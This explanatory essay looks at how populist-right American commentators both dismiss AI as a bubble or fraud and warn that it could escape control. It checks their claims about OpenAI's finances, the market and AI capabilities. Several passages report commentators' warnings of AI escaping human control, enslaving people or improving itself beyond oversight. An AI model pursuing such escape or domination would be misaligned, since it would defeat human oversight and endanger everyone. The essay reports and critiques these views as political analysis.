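# AI as Hype and AI as Threat in Populist-Right Commentary

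## The outlets, the speakers and the two claims

Commentators on the nationalist and populist wing of the American right make two claims against artificial intelligence (AI). One is that AI is hype: an investment bubble, a technology that does less than its makers promise, or a fraud on the taxpayer. The other is that AI is a threat, because machines more capable than people could escape control and dominate or destroy humanity. The same outlet often publishes both claims, and sometimes the same person makes both.

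In the second half of 2025, Blaze Media, a conservative news and podcast company, published both the claim that AI is a threat and the claim that it is hype. In *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), dated 12 July, the company's co-founder Glenn Beck reacted to Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI had unveiled three days earlier. Beck said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do was getting close, and that the step from there to machines far beyond human intelligence "could be overnight". He suggested that AI might soon make humanity obsolete. In November, Daniel Horowitz, a senior editor at the company, focused on the industry's debt in *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays*. He described "a debt-driven accounting loop that would make Enron blush", referring to the energy company that hid its losses with false accounts until it collapsed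 in 2001. He added that productivity gains from AI were not driving the bubble.

The two claims can appear in the same speech. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, reported a speech that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, gave in Washington on 15 September 2026. Bannon spoke of the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside" of AI and accused AI executives of wanting the public to cover "potential bailouts when they come".

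### The populist right and the tech right

The populist right consists of nationalist conservatives who set ordinary citizens against political, financial and technological elites. The tech right is a different camp, made up largely of investors and company founders, that wants American firms to build AI quickly and under few rules. Both camps supported Trump's return to office.

Two of its members, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, come up repeatedly in this dispute. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser in November 2025, when OPB's *Here’s why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025) quoted him denying that a bust was beginning. He called the spending "an investment super-cycle". Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His partner Ben Horowitz (not the Blaze columnist) said in the same OPB piece that the market did not look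 like a bubble to him at all.

The two camps briefly tried to unite. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, recalls Trump's second inauguration, where Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Musk and Sundar Pichai stood in a line behind the president. The next month Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a partnership between the technology industry and pro-family conservatives, arguing that technology could make it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children. Ehrett thinks the alliance failed within a year and was bound to fail, because the two sides hold incompatible ideas of what a human person is.

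Populists put this more harshly. Chronicles, a populist magazine, says the real division is between "humanists" and "transhumanists". Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology, in some versions by merging with machines. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* stretches the word to cover anyone who wants AI development to speed up, and so treats Vice President JD Vance, like Andreessen, as an opponent. It concedes that nobody can stop AI or roll it back and asks only for limits on the harm, though many populists want much more.

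### The speakers and their outlets

Bannon hosts *War Room*, a political podcast with a large following among Trump's supporters. Salon reported that in June 2025 he told listeners that AI would bring the most radical transformation in human history, that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of it, and that it "must be stopped."

Much of *War Room*'s material on AI came from Joe Allen, whose title there was "transhumanism editor", according to Smith (2026) in *AI loses a Dallas debate*. Allen used to set up lights and sound for concerts. Gold, in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, describes him as a graduate of Boston University's religion and science program who now tours the country, with stops at churches, warning that the "tech elite" want to replace God with a religion of AI. He left the podcast after five years to help start Humans First, a campaign group that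 opposes the big AI companies, according to Spitfire News, which cited an earlier profile in *TIME*. In a September 2026 debate covered by Gizmodo, he called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" and compared a data center to an unwanted neighborhood mosque.

His opponent that night was Joe Lonsdale, a member of the tech right who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* (2026) counted five uses of the immigrant phrase and concluded from the applause that the audience favored Allen.

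At Blaze Media, Beck is the star broadcaster as well as a co-founder. Horowitz hosts a podcast, *Conservative Review*, besides editing.

James Rickards writes mainly for investors. Penguin Random House's page for *MoneyGPT*, his book on AI and finance, describes him as a Wall Street veteran and former adviser to the Department of Defense. He also sells forecasts. In August 2026, a press release promoted his presentation on a coming AI crash (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

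Three more outlets are part of the same political scene. Pat Buchanan and two colleagues founded the magazine *The American Conservative* in 2002 to oppose the Iraq war, and it still opposes foreign intervention and free trade. *Compact*, an online magazine founded in 2022, mixes social conservatism with left-leaning economics and publishes writers from both the left and the right. Breitbart is a widely read news site that Bannon chaired before and after his months in the White House.

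### Bubbles, AGI and superintelligence

In an investment bubble, buyers push the price of an asset far above what it can earn, largely because they expect to resell it for more. When new buyers run short, the price falls fast. If companies have borrowed heavily against those prices, lenders lose money too.

One rough gauge is the price-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. *The Coming AI Bust* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) gave a ratio of 54 for the chipmaker Nvidia in October 2025, 66 for Oracle, 86 for Broadcom and 126 for AMD. At 54, a buyer pays $54 for each dollar of annual profit. That can still be a sensible purchase if profits grow quickly enough, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove there is a bubble.

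Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Usage varies, however. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions of AGI that ranged from human-level ability, through skill at economically useful work, to a new form of life. Beck uses AGI to mean a machine that can do everything a human can and is "the best at it", which is close to superintelligence. Rickards treats the two terms as synonyms. A commentator who says AGI has arrived and another who says it never will may therefore mean different things by the term.

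Beck's "overnight" depends on the idea that an AI good enough at designing AI could build a better version of itself, which could then build a better one still. Salon traces current talk of this runaway process, the "singularity", back at least to a 1993 paper by the mathematician Vernor Vinge.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. It is somewhat broader than an existential threat, which Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, defines as anything that could cause human extinction or an irreversible decline of civilization. Even machines far less intelligent than a superintelligence could pose a catastrophic risk. Rickards, for example, warns in his book that AI without human instinct makes nuclear war more likely.

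### Three ways to call AI hype, and one warning

"AI is hype" can mean at least three things, and commentators slide between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

The valuation claim is that AI companies' share prices are far higher than their future earnings justify, so a crash is likely. In *Superintelligence Will Never Arrive*, Rickards (2025) calls the market a "super-bubble" and thinks a crash could cut share prices by half or more, though he also calls AI a revolutionary technology. The claim need not apply equally to every company. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) compares Nvidia to the merchants in a gold rush, who earn steady profits selling picks and shovels while the miners may lose everything.

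The capability claim is that AI systems can do much less than their makers say, or that they will soon stop improving. Either can be true without the other, since a weak system may improve quickly and a strong one may stall. Rickards asserts both, writing that computers can only find existing information and lack common sense, and that AI is nearing limits on energy and training data.

The fraud claim is that AI companies knowingly deceive investors, taxpayers or the public. High prices alone do not establish fraud, because a bubble can form even when every executive sincerely believes the forecasts. Horowitz makes the fraud claim when he compares OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to a Ponzi scheme, in which the organizer pays early investors with later investors' money. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who is not a populist, made a related but milder charge to Salon. He regards many of the industry's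 own warnings about superintelligence as marketing, because such talk helps companies raise funds.

Some populists also give the takeover warning, that AI more capable than people could escape control and dominate or destroy humanity. They rely heavily on people they distrust as sources for it. Allen asked the Dallas audience "Who says that?" about the prospect of AI killing everyone, and answered, "The people making it." When Beck told listeners in 2026 that AGI might already exist, he cited Andreessen.

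### Timeline

- November 2024: Taggart (2024), in *James Rickards*, presents Rickards's new book on AI as a threat to the financial order.
- July 2025: Rickards's column against superintelligence circulates on other sites by the 6th; Beck's countdown to it appears on the 12th.
- November 2025: OpenAI's finance chief speaks of a federal "backstop" for data-center loans, as Fortune (2025) reports, and Horowitz replies with his bubble column.
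- 29 December 2025: Beck gives the world 18 months before it looks vastly different, in Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025).
- 2 June 2026: Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) relays Andreessen's statement that AGI is already here.
- 15 September 2026: Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders speak at the same Washington event for human control of AI.

### Why safety advocates care

AI safety advocates, researchers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic risks from AI, have courted these commentators. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, organized the September event, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was Beck's guest in Blaze Media's *MIT professor’s 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*. Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety,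 another nonprofit, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

The partnership was attractive because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress that spring, and a warning from Bannon reaches people who would never read a paper on AI alignment. But an ally's warning carries less weight if the same ally, or a close colleague, says the technology barely works. Critics already suspect that the partnership is a disguise. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter *The Dossier*, told conservatives that Humans First had put a new "wrapper" on an old regulatory program, a charge that the group's leader, Amy Kremer, rejects.

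Advocates also need to know what their allies will support. Sanders and Bannon appeared on stage together and both disliked AI billionaires, but Curi noted that Sanders wanted a treaty with China while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. A commentator who mainly objects to bailouts may fight hard against loan guarantees but take little interest in testing models for dangerous behavior. If the crash that Horowitz and Rickards expect happens, some of the anger at AI companies may fade, even if AI systems have not become any safer.

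## The case that AI is a bubble or a fraud

Horowitz makes the fullest version of this case in his November 2025 column, where he shifts between all three claims. He makes the valuation claim when he writes that a crash is certain, and the fraud claim when he writes that Wall Street and Washington are "colluding" to prop up stock prices. He comes close to the capability claim when he denies that the boom reflects AI "transforming productivity". Several of his facts are wrong, but his central arithmetic is mostly correct.

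### The backstop affair

The column starts from a remark by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, about a backstop, which is a government promise to cover losses on private loans. A lender with that promise takes less risk, so it charges less interest and lends more against the same asset.

Friar raised the idea at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments for financing. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a subsidy, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Asked if that meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered, "Exactly." She added that she had nothing to announce.

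Horowitz wrongly places the interview at CNBC. The mistake is understandable, since CNBC covered the event, as Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop* shows, but a news story on his own site, The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending*, places it correctly. His handling of the quotation is worse. He attributes the interviewer's phrase "some federal backstop" to Friar and cuts the words "for chip investment". The misattribution doesn't distort her meaning much, because she had already used the word "backstop". But the cut lets him tell readers that OpenAI needed the guarantee for the loans behind its "data-center empire". Chips go into data centers, so the difference is not huge, but it matters for what came next.

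Friar withdrew the word that night. The next day David Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a long denial. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that by 7 November administration officials were calling the idea dead.

Horowitz writes that Altman then conceded he was seeking loan guarantees for infrastructure, "just not for software". Horowitz argues that this distinction "exposes the scam". But according to CIOL's (2025) detailed review of the post, Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers and acknowledged talks about guarantees for American chip factories. He said nothing in the post about guarantees for infrastructure in general.

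Horowitz's "smoking gun" is an 11-page letter that OpenAI sent to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. OpenAI posted the letter on its website, and its signatory, global affairs chief Christopher Lehane (2025), put a notice on the first page approving it for public release, but Horowitz says it leaked. Lehane wrote of helping to "counter the PRC"; Horowitz puts "compete with China" in quotation marks, a phrase Lehane never used. Horowitz repeated both errors in another column for The Blaze in June 2026, seven months after the site's reporter had told readers where OpenAI had posted the letter.

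As Horowitz reports, Lehane did ask for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees", but for manufacturers, such as those that make transformers and cables for the power grid or produce copper and electrical steel. OpenAI would have gained indirectly, from faster and cheaper supplies.

Horowitz leaves out another request in the letter that suits his case better. Lehane wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centers, which would "de-risk early investment". That would have put public money into the same buildings for which Altman said he wanted no guarantee. Critics including the AI commentator Gary Marcus noticed the tension at once, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025). Altman replied that tax credits were "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", as quoted by the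 trade site PYMNTS. Taxpayers carry some of the burden either way, but he has a point about the difference. A tax credit costs the Treasury a known share of whatever a company builds, while a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails, when it may cost a great deal.

PYMNTS also mentions a September 2025 white paper in which OpenAI urged federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Friar asked for nearly the same thing on stage and then took it back. The white paper is better evidence than anything in the October letter, but Horowitz doesn't cite it.

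Horowitz does cite an interview that Altman gave to the economist Tyler Cowen. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* has the full exchange, recorded on 17 October. Cowen asked whether Washington would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. Altman answered that once something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", and he mentioned past financial crises, so Horowitz is right that he had money in mind. But Horowitz omits that Altman went on to say he didn't want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. Horowitz treats the remark as a plan, though as a description of what governments do in a crash it is hardly controversial (Cowen called it inevitable). Altman did shift his position in his November post, where he tied the phrase to catastrophes such as a nation-scale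 cyberattack, which is narrower than what he had told Cowen.

The suspicion extended beyond populists to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. In a letter of 18 November that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she asked the White House about the same tax credit and loan guarantees. She too stretched Lehane's request on behalf of manufacturers into one that could prop up OpenAI's data centers. Horowitz is sure that OpenAI is entangling itself with the government on purpose, but Warren wrote only that it "may" be.

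### $13 billion and $1.4 trillion

Horowitz's best point is a question he borrowed from Brad Gerstner, an investor, who asked Altman on a podcast how a company with $13 billion in yearly revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Horowitz prints only Altman's retort, an offer to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Ma (2025) recounts more of the answer in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*. Altman said that revenue was well above $13 billion and growing steeply. He called the spending a "forward bet" on ChatGPT, renting out computing power, consumer devices and AI that automates science. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might reach $100 billion a year by 2028 or 2029, Altman proposed 2027.

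The missing half of the answer does not help OpenAI's case. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13 billion after all. Altman's higher figure, $20 billion, was an annualized rate for the end of the year, which for a fast-growing company always exceeds its revenue over the previous twelve months.

The $1.4 trillion isn't a yearly bill either. Altman spread it over about eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That is about 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, not the 108 times that Horowitz's pairing suggests. The gap is still enormous, and would be in 2027 even if Altman's boldest guess came true. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, less than a third of the average, so most of the spending lies ahead, if it happens at all. Ma noted that Microsoft's accounts implied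 a $12 billion loss for OpenAI in a single quarter of 2025, and *After the AI Crash* cites the company's own expectation of negative cash flow until 2030.

In an earlier column, The Blaze's *Time to pump the brakes on Big Tech’s AI boondoggle*, Horowitz used a subtler measure, free cash flow, which he took from Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments. At Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, it rose in step with profits from 2016 to 2023. After that, profits rose 73% while free cash flow fell 30%. Profits can look healthy long after a company has spent the cash on a data center, because accountants spread the cost over the years the company expects to use it.

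If these bets fail, the losses will spread beyond a few firms. Hubert Horan writes in American Affairs that companies closely linked to generative AI accounted for 80% of the stock market's growth across much of 2025. Seven of them made up about a third of the value of all listed American companies, so anyone with an ordinary index fund in a retirement account has a stake in OpenAI's finances.

### Circular deals, Enron and Ponzi

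The "accounting loop" in Horowitz's column is a real practice, which analysts call circular financing. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing power, and the cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia, so some of the money Nvidia records as sales may originally have been its own. Fortune (2025) pointed out that suppliers in many industries finance their customers to some degree, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. But the loop makes demand look stronger than it would with outside customers alone, and a failure at any company in the loop hurts the others.

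Mind Matters (2025), a news and commentary site critical of AI claims, made the same comparison with Enron that Horowitz did. The comparison is half right, because both cases involve companies whose revenue depends on deals with partners they finance. But Enron concealed its debts, while Nvidia announced its investment publicly. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a skeptic of the industry's borrowing who granted that this time "companies are not hiding it". Nvidia rejected the Enron comparison in a memo that soon leaked. Where's Your Ed At published a hostile account of that memo but conceded the point in its title, *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*.

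Early in 2026, *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (Marcus, 2026) reported that Nvidia was hinting at a smaller deal, closer to $20 billion. That supports the valuation claim, because investors had priced in demand that depended partly on the larger promise, but it doesn't show that anyone falsified accounts.

Horowitz hardened his "Ponzi" claim over time. In November 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's debt-to-revenue ratio "looks like a Ponzi scheme". Such a ratio doesn't show that a company is a Ponzi scheme, and much of the $1.4 trillion was planned spending rather than debt. By June 2026 he had dropped the hedge, writing in The Blaze that technology companies, land developers and venture capital firms "understand that this is a Ponzi scheme". He says they are hurrying to list their companies on the stock market so that index funds, and through them pension funds, have to buy the shares. He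 offers no document or witness to show that they believe it is a Ponzi scheme.

### Horowitz on the machines

Horowitz says much less about what AI can do. In his column on Big Tech's "boondoggle", written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called the model "a bust for the most part" and described an industry that "stalls", but he also acknowledged that nobody denies AI's "future promise". His November line on productivity is ambiguous too. Read strictly, it is about why share prices rose, and it leaves open whether AI makes anyone more productive.

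Some of his evidence weakens his case. In June 2026 he reported that Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for two AI coding tools in four months. He offers this as proof that the tools cost too much. They may be too expensive, but such heavy use suggests that the engineers found them useful.

### Rickards's argument that superintelligence will never arrive

In July 2025, James Rickards disputed the belief in superintelligence that underlies AI valuations. Altman later gave an argument that depends on this belief, when Cowen asked him for the best case that AI is not a bubble. He replied that nobody knows how far past human-level intelligence machines can go, or what people could do with them.

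Rickards relies most on abductive reasoning, which infers the explanation that would best account for a puzzling observation, as when a doctor sees a rash and thinks of measles. Deduction, by contrast, derives what must follow from given premises, and induction generalizes from many cases. Rickards equates abduction with common sense or gut instinct and says that no developer has ever coded it. He describes a contest in which an AI system and children aged three to seven had to draw a circle using a ruler, a teapot or a third, useless object, such as a stove. The system picked the ruler, apparently because rulers and compasses are both drafting tools, while the children traced the bottom of the teapot. Rickards predicts that the result "will not vary in future contests".

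The fact that nobody has coded an ability doesn't show that no machine can have it. Developers train modern language models on vast numbers of examples, and the models acquire skills that nobody coded line by line. The contest involved one system and one teapot, so it doesn't establish a limit for all machines.

Rickards next cites a "Law of Conservation of Information in Search", which he says is backed by rigorous mathematical proofs. He takes it to mean that a computer can find existing information faster than people can, but that AI "cannot find anything new". The argument depends on what counts as existing information. The proof of a theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians wrote down long ago, so in one sense it already exists, even if nobody finds it for a century. If such a proof counts as existing information, the law limits human mathematicians as much as machines, but if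 it counts as new, a single such proof by a machine would refute his claim.

He also argues from material limits, and this part of his case is stronger because it rests on ordinary empirical claims. He says that each small advance needs exponentially more energy, and that AI-written text is filling the internet, so later models train on the mistakes of earlier ones. He quotes a paper by Apple researchers who found that the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. He adds that newcomers can train cheap systems on the output of expensive ones, which would ruin the big companies' profit forecasts. This last argument is about valuation and fits poorly with the others, since cheap copies threaten profits only if they are good.

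Rickards also gave a hostage to fortune. Altman had forecast that AI would produce "novel insights" by 2026, and Rickards dismissed this as nonsense.

On 2 August 2026 he returned to the theme in *AI's Hidden Problem Isn't Chips. It's Electricity* (2026), a GlobeNewswire press release from the publisher of his investment newsletter. "AI progress is beginning to slow," he said, arguing that electricity supply would not keep up and that the industry's limits were becoming "impossible to hide". The release advertises his forecasts and includes no measurement of the slowdown. He also has a commercial tie to Bannon's *War Room*.

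### Bannon, ZeroHedge and The Federalist

On 6 November 2025, the day of Altman's denial, Bannon told his listeners that the AI executives were "boy geniuses" who had "really never accomplished anything in their lives". Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* has the clip. Bannon called them "completely and totally incompetent" except in "a very narrow area of tech". With that exception, he was attacking their judgment and experience, and mostly did not dispute their ability to build AI. He also said that the country had bet its economy on them and gave a "storm warning", which is a loose form of the valuation claim.

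Just after Altman's post, ZeroHedge, a financial news site with a large right-wing readership, published an article on the remark. *Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Needs A Government Bailout* called Friar's comment "a carefully planted trial balloon" meant to prepare the public for a rescue. The facts fit that theory, but they also fit the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI's finance chief spoke loosely on stage and her boss was annoyed.

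An early warning came in August 2024, when The Federalist's *All Too Predictably, Reality Is Puncturing The AI Hype Bubble* (2024) suggested that the bubble might finally be bursting, after Nvidia's stock had fallen about 30% from its high. The piece is unusual in calling both the optimism and the pessimism about AI overblown. On 17 October 2026, Charles Gasparino of the New York Post wrote that the bubble was about to burst as the dot-com bubble had in March 2000. Hartmann (2026), in *Wall Street Insider Sounds Alarm, Warns AI Bubble Is About to Pop*, relayed the column to a left-wing audience with evident pleasure.

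### The market in late 2026

Gasparino's timing was good. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

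Commentators drew opposite lessons from the fall. In *Thanks, Democrats*, written for the conservative site Hot Air, Strom (2026) blamed Democrats who wanted to ban some kinds of AI, which implies that prices had been sound until politicians frightened investors. From the left, National Memo's *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast* (2026) welcomed the fall because a bubble sends money to the wrong places. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, found investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centers. Strom's explanation therefore has some merit, but it leaves out the worries about financing and returns, which Horowitz had been writing about for a year.

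Nvidia's results count against this. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Profits that large partly justify the high price-earnings ratio Nvidia had in 2025. They are weaker evidence about its customers, because Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending and would look just as strong in the last good quarter before a bust as in a lasting boom. Friar insisted on 30 April that OpenAI faced "a vertical wall of demand", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) reported, while the company declined to disclose its revenue.

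Two days after Nvidia's results, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the stock closed its first day up 17%, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. *After the AI Crash* had put its 2025 revenue at $4 billion. Its sales have grown since, but buyers at that price are paying mainly for future earnings. The shares dropped below the offer price within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Thomas Terrats, Fortune, December 2026). By 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). Swings that large suggest that investors have very little idea what the company is worth.

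The valuation claim is unresolved. Rickards spoke of a fall of 50% or more, and nothing like that had happened to the broad market by early December. But he named no date and warned that the bubble could last longer than anyone expected, so no run of good quarters could prove him wrong. He also sensibly advised readers not to bet against the main indexes.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The capability claim has held up much worse. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic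 version of the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The proofs establish that no one can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also described a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its human co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

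These are the "novel insights" that Rickards called nonsense, and they came in the year Altman had named. They are not isolated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. If these proofs are not new because they were implicit in the axioms, then nothing in mathematics is new, and Rickards's law gives no reason to think that machines will stay below people.

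His claim of a slowdown is also wrong. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a September 2026 note from Epoch, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If progress were starting to slow, later models should fall below that trend, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which was above the trend and five points higher than the previous record (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*). The same evidence refutes Horowitz's remark about a stalled industry.

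Only a fairly narrow version of the capability claim still holds. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, but most paid work can't be checked that way. Electricity may still limit AI, as Rickards expects, but later and at a higher level of ability than he thought. A company whose model proves theorems can also still lose money on every customer. Horowitz's worry about costs doesn't depend on his claim that GPT-5 was a bust, and his column would be stronger without that claim.

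### What the record shows about fraud

The documents show that OpenAI publicly asked the government for tax credits that would have covered its data centers. It had also proposed loan guarantees for chip purchases two months before its finance chief, Friar, endorsed a federal backstop in an interview. She withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. Altman told Gerstner that revenue was well above $13 billion, and the total for the year was about $13 billion. He may have meant the faster rate of late 2025, but an investor who thought he meant revenue for the full year would have had the wrong figure.

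That is a record of lobbying, salesmanship and a denial worded narrowly enough to allow for the tax credit. Horowitz and ZeroHedge go beyond that record when they assert that executives privately expect the business to fail and are arranging for taxpayers to absorb the loss. To show fraud, they would need something like an internal forecast that contradicts what the company told investors, or books that hide a liability, and neither has produced such evidence. Newspapers had already reported OpenAI's losses, which a fraudulent company would likely hide, when Horowitz wrote his column.

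## The warning that machines could dominate people

People who warn of an AI takeover assume that AI works and will soon work too well. Glenn Beck describes a progression from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to AGI and then superintelligence. In Blaze Media's account of a December 2025 broadcast, the superintelligence then reaches the singularity, when it improves itself faster than anyone can control or follow, and people have to merge with machines or fall behind.

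Beck puts self-improvement oddly late in this sequence. People who expect a sudden jump usually put it one stage earlier, as the process that turns AGI into superintelligence. Beck says that step could happen overnight, but he brings in self-improvement only afterward, which leaves the step without a cause. Moving self-improvement one stage earlier would easily fix this.

Beck is also vague about what the machines would do to people. In July 2025, Blaze Media reported that he had likened people to ants compared with Grok 4's intellect and said nobody knew how it would view them. The article adds that superintelligence would make humanity obsolete. Obsolescence isn't yet domination, because obsolete workers can still vote, own property and switch machines off. The physicist Max Tegmark went further as Beck's guest later that year. According to Blaze Media, he called the contest to build superintelligence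 a "suicide race" because people would end up as slaves to a digital master whichever country won. Tegmark also appeared with Joe Allen on Steve Bannon's *War Room* on 22 October 2025.

Beck used Grok 4 as evidence in July 2025, but he handled it badly. He claimed that it scored 100% on any test in any field, yet the same article gives its score as 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to measure progress toward AGI. He also placed the AI of the day in the narrow stage, though a chatbot that can answer questions in both physics and engineering was surely past that stage.

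### How Beck's forecasts have fared

In December 2025, Beck predicted that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out whole tasks by themselves, would be a standard technology by Christmas 2026. This is his most checkable forecast, and with three weeks left, it has proved mostly right. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, reports that these systems increasingly work as agents on long tasks, with growing autonomy. But Beck was describing a personal assistant that spends its owner's money and negotiates deals while the owner does nothing, and it is much less clear that ordinary households use agents this way.

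The larger forecast from the same broadcast, that the world would look vastly different and worse within 18 months, runs until the end of June 2027. An earlier forecast has already expired. In July 2025 Beck said that this was the last year before things got "really weird". Before that year ended, an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture. That result was fairly weird, but the forecast was so vague that it is hard to think of a year in AI that would have proved him wrong.

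Beck also repeated Elon Musk's predictions that Grok 4 would drive breakthroughs in materials science within six months and uncover new physical laws by 2027. "These are not fantasies," Beck said. The first deadline passed in January 2026. When Beck announced in June that AGI had arrived, he cited Marc Andreessen's word and doctors' use of chatbots but did not mention new materials.

That announcement was a revision, since Beck had said for years that AGI would upend society by 2030. According to Blaze Media, he now accepted Andreessen's statement that the latest chatbots outperform top human experts in many domains. Six months earlier, Beck had set a higher standard, a machine that can do everything a human can, and do it best. No system had met that standard by November 2026, when Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI (the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers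 intend), gave an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Christiano saw a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year, which means that it did not yet exist. Beck has a better case under the looser definition of AGI, which requires only that a machine match people.

He took the news calmly. Most of the June broadcast concerned displaced experts and people who would believe whatever a chatbot told them, and he called the upside "staggering" because a teenager could now launch a product that used to take millions in capital. This is a surprising focus for someone who had said that superintelligence might follow AGI overnight. Half a year later, superintelligence had not arrived. He was not strictly wrong, since he had said only "could be", but the fast version of the forecast looks worse with each month after the date he accepted.

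In August Beck went further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a podcast that humanity was now "in the singularity" and that he was delighted. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck's URGENT warning* (2026), Beck took the remark at face value and compared the singularity to a black hole, saying "You cannot reverse the engines." But in the sequence Beck himself described, the singularity requires a superintelligence, and none existed. His advice also contradicted the comparison, because it assumed people could still affect what happened. He wanted America to keep China from controlling the outcome, and he wanted towns to bargain hard with data-center builders, for instance by making them pay part of everybody's electricity bill. Tegmark had told him in 2025 that the industry's favorite trick was to persuade people that nobody could stop superintelligence. By August Beck was relying on Altman's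 remark to tell his listeners much the same thing.

### Bannon's demon

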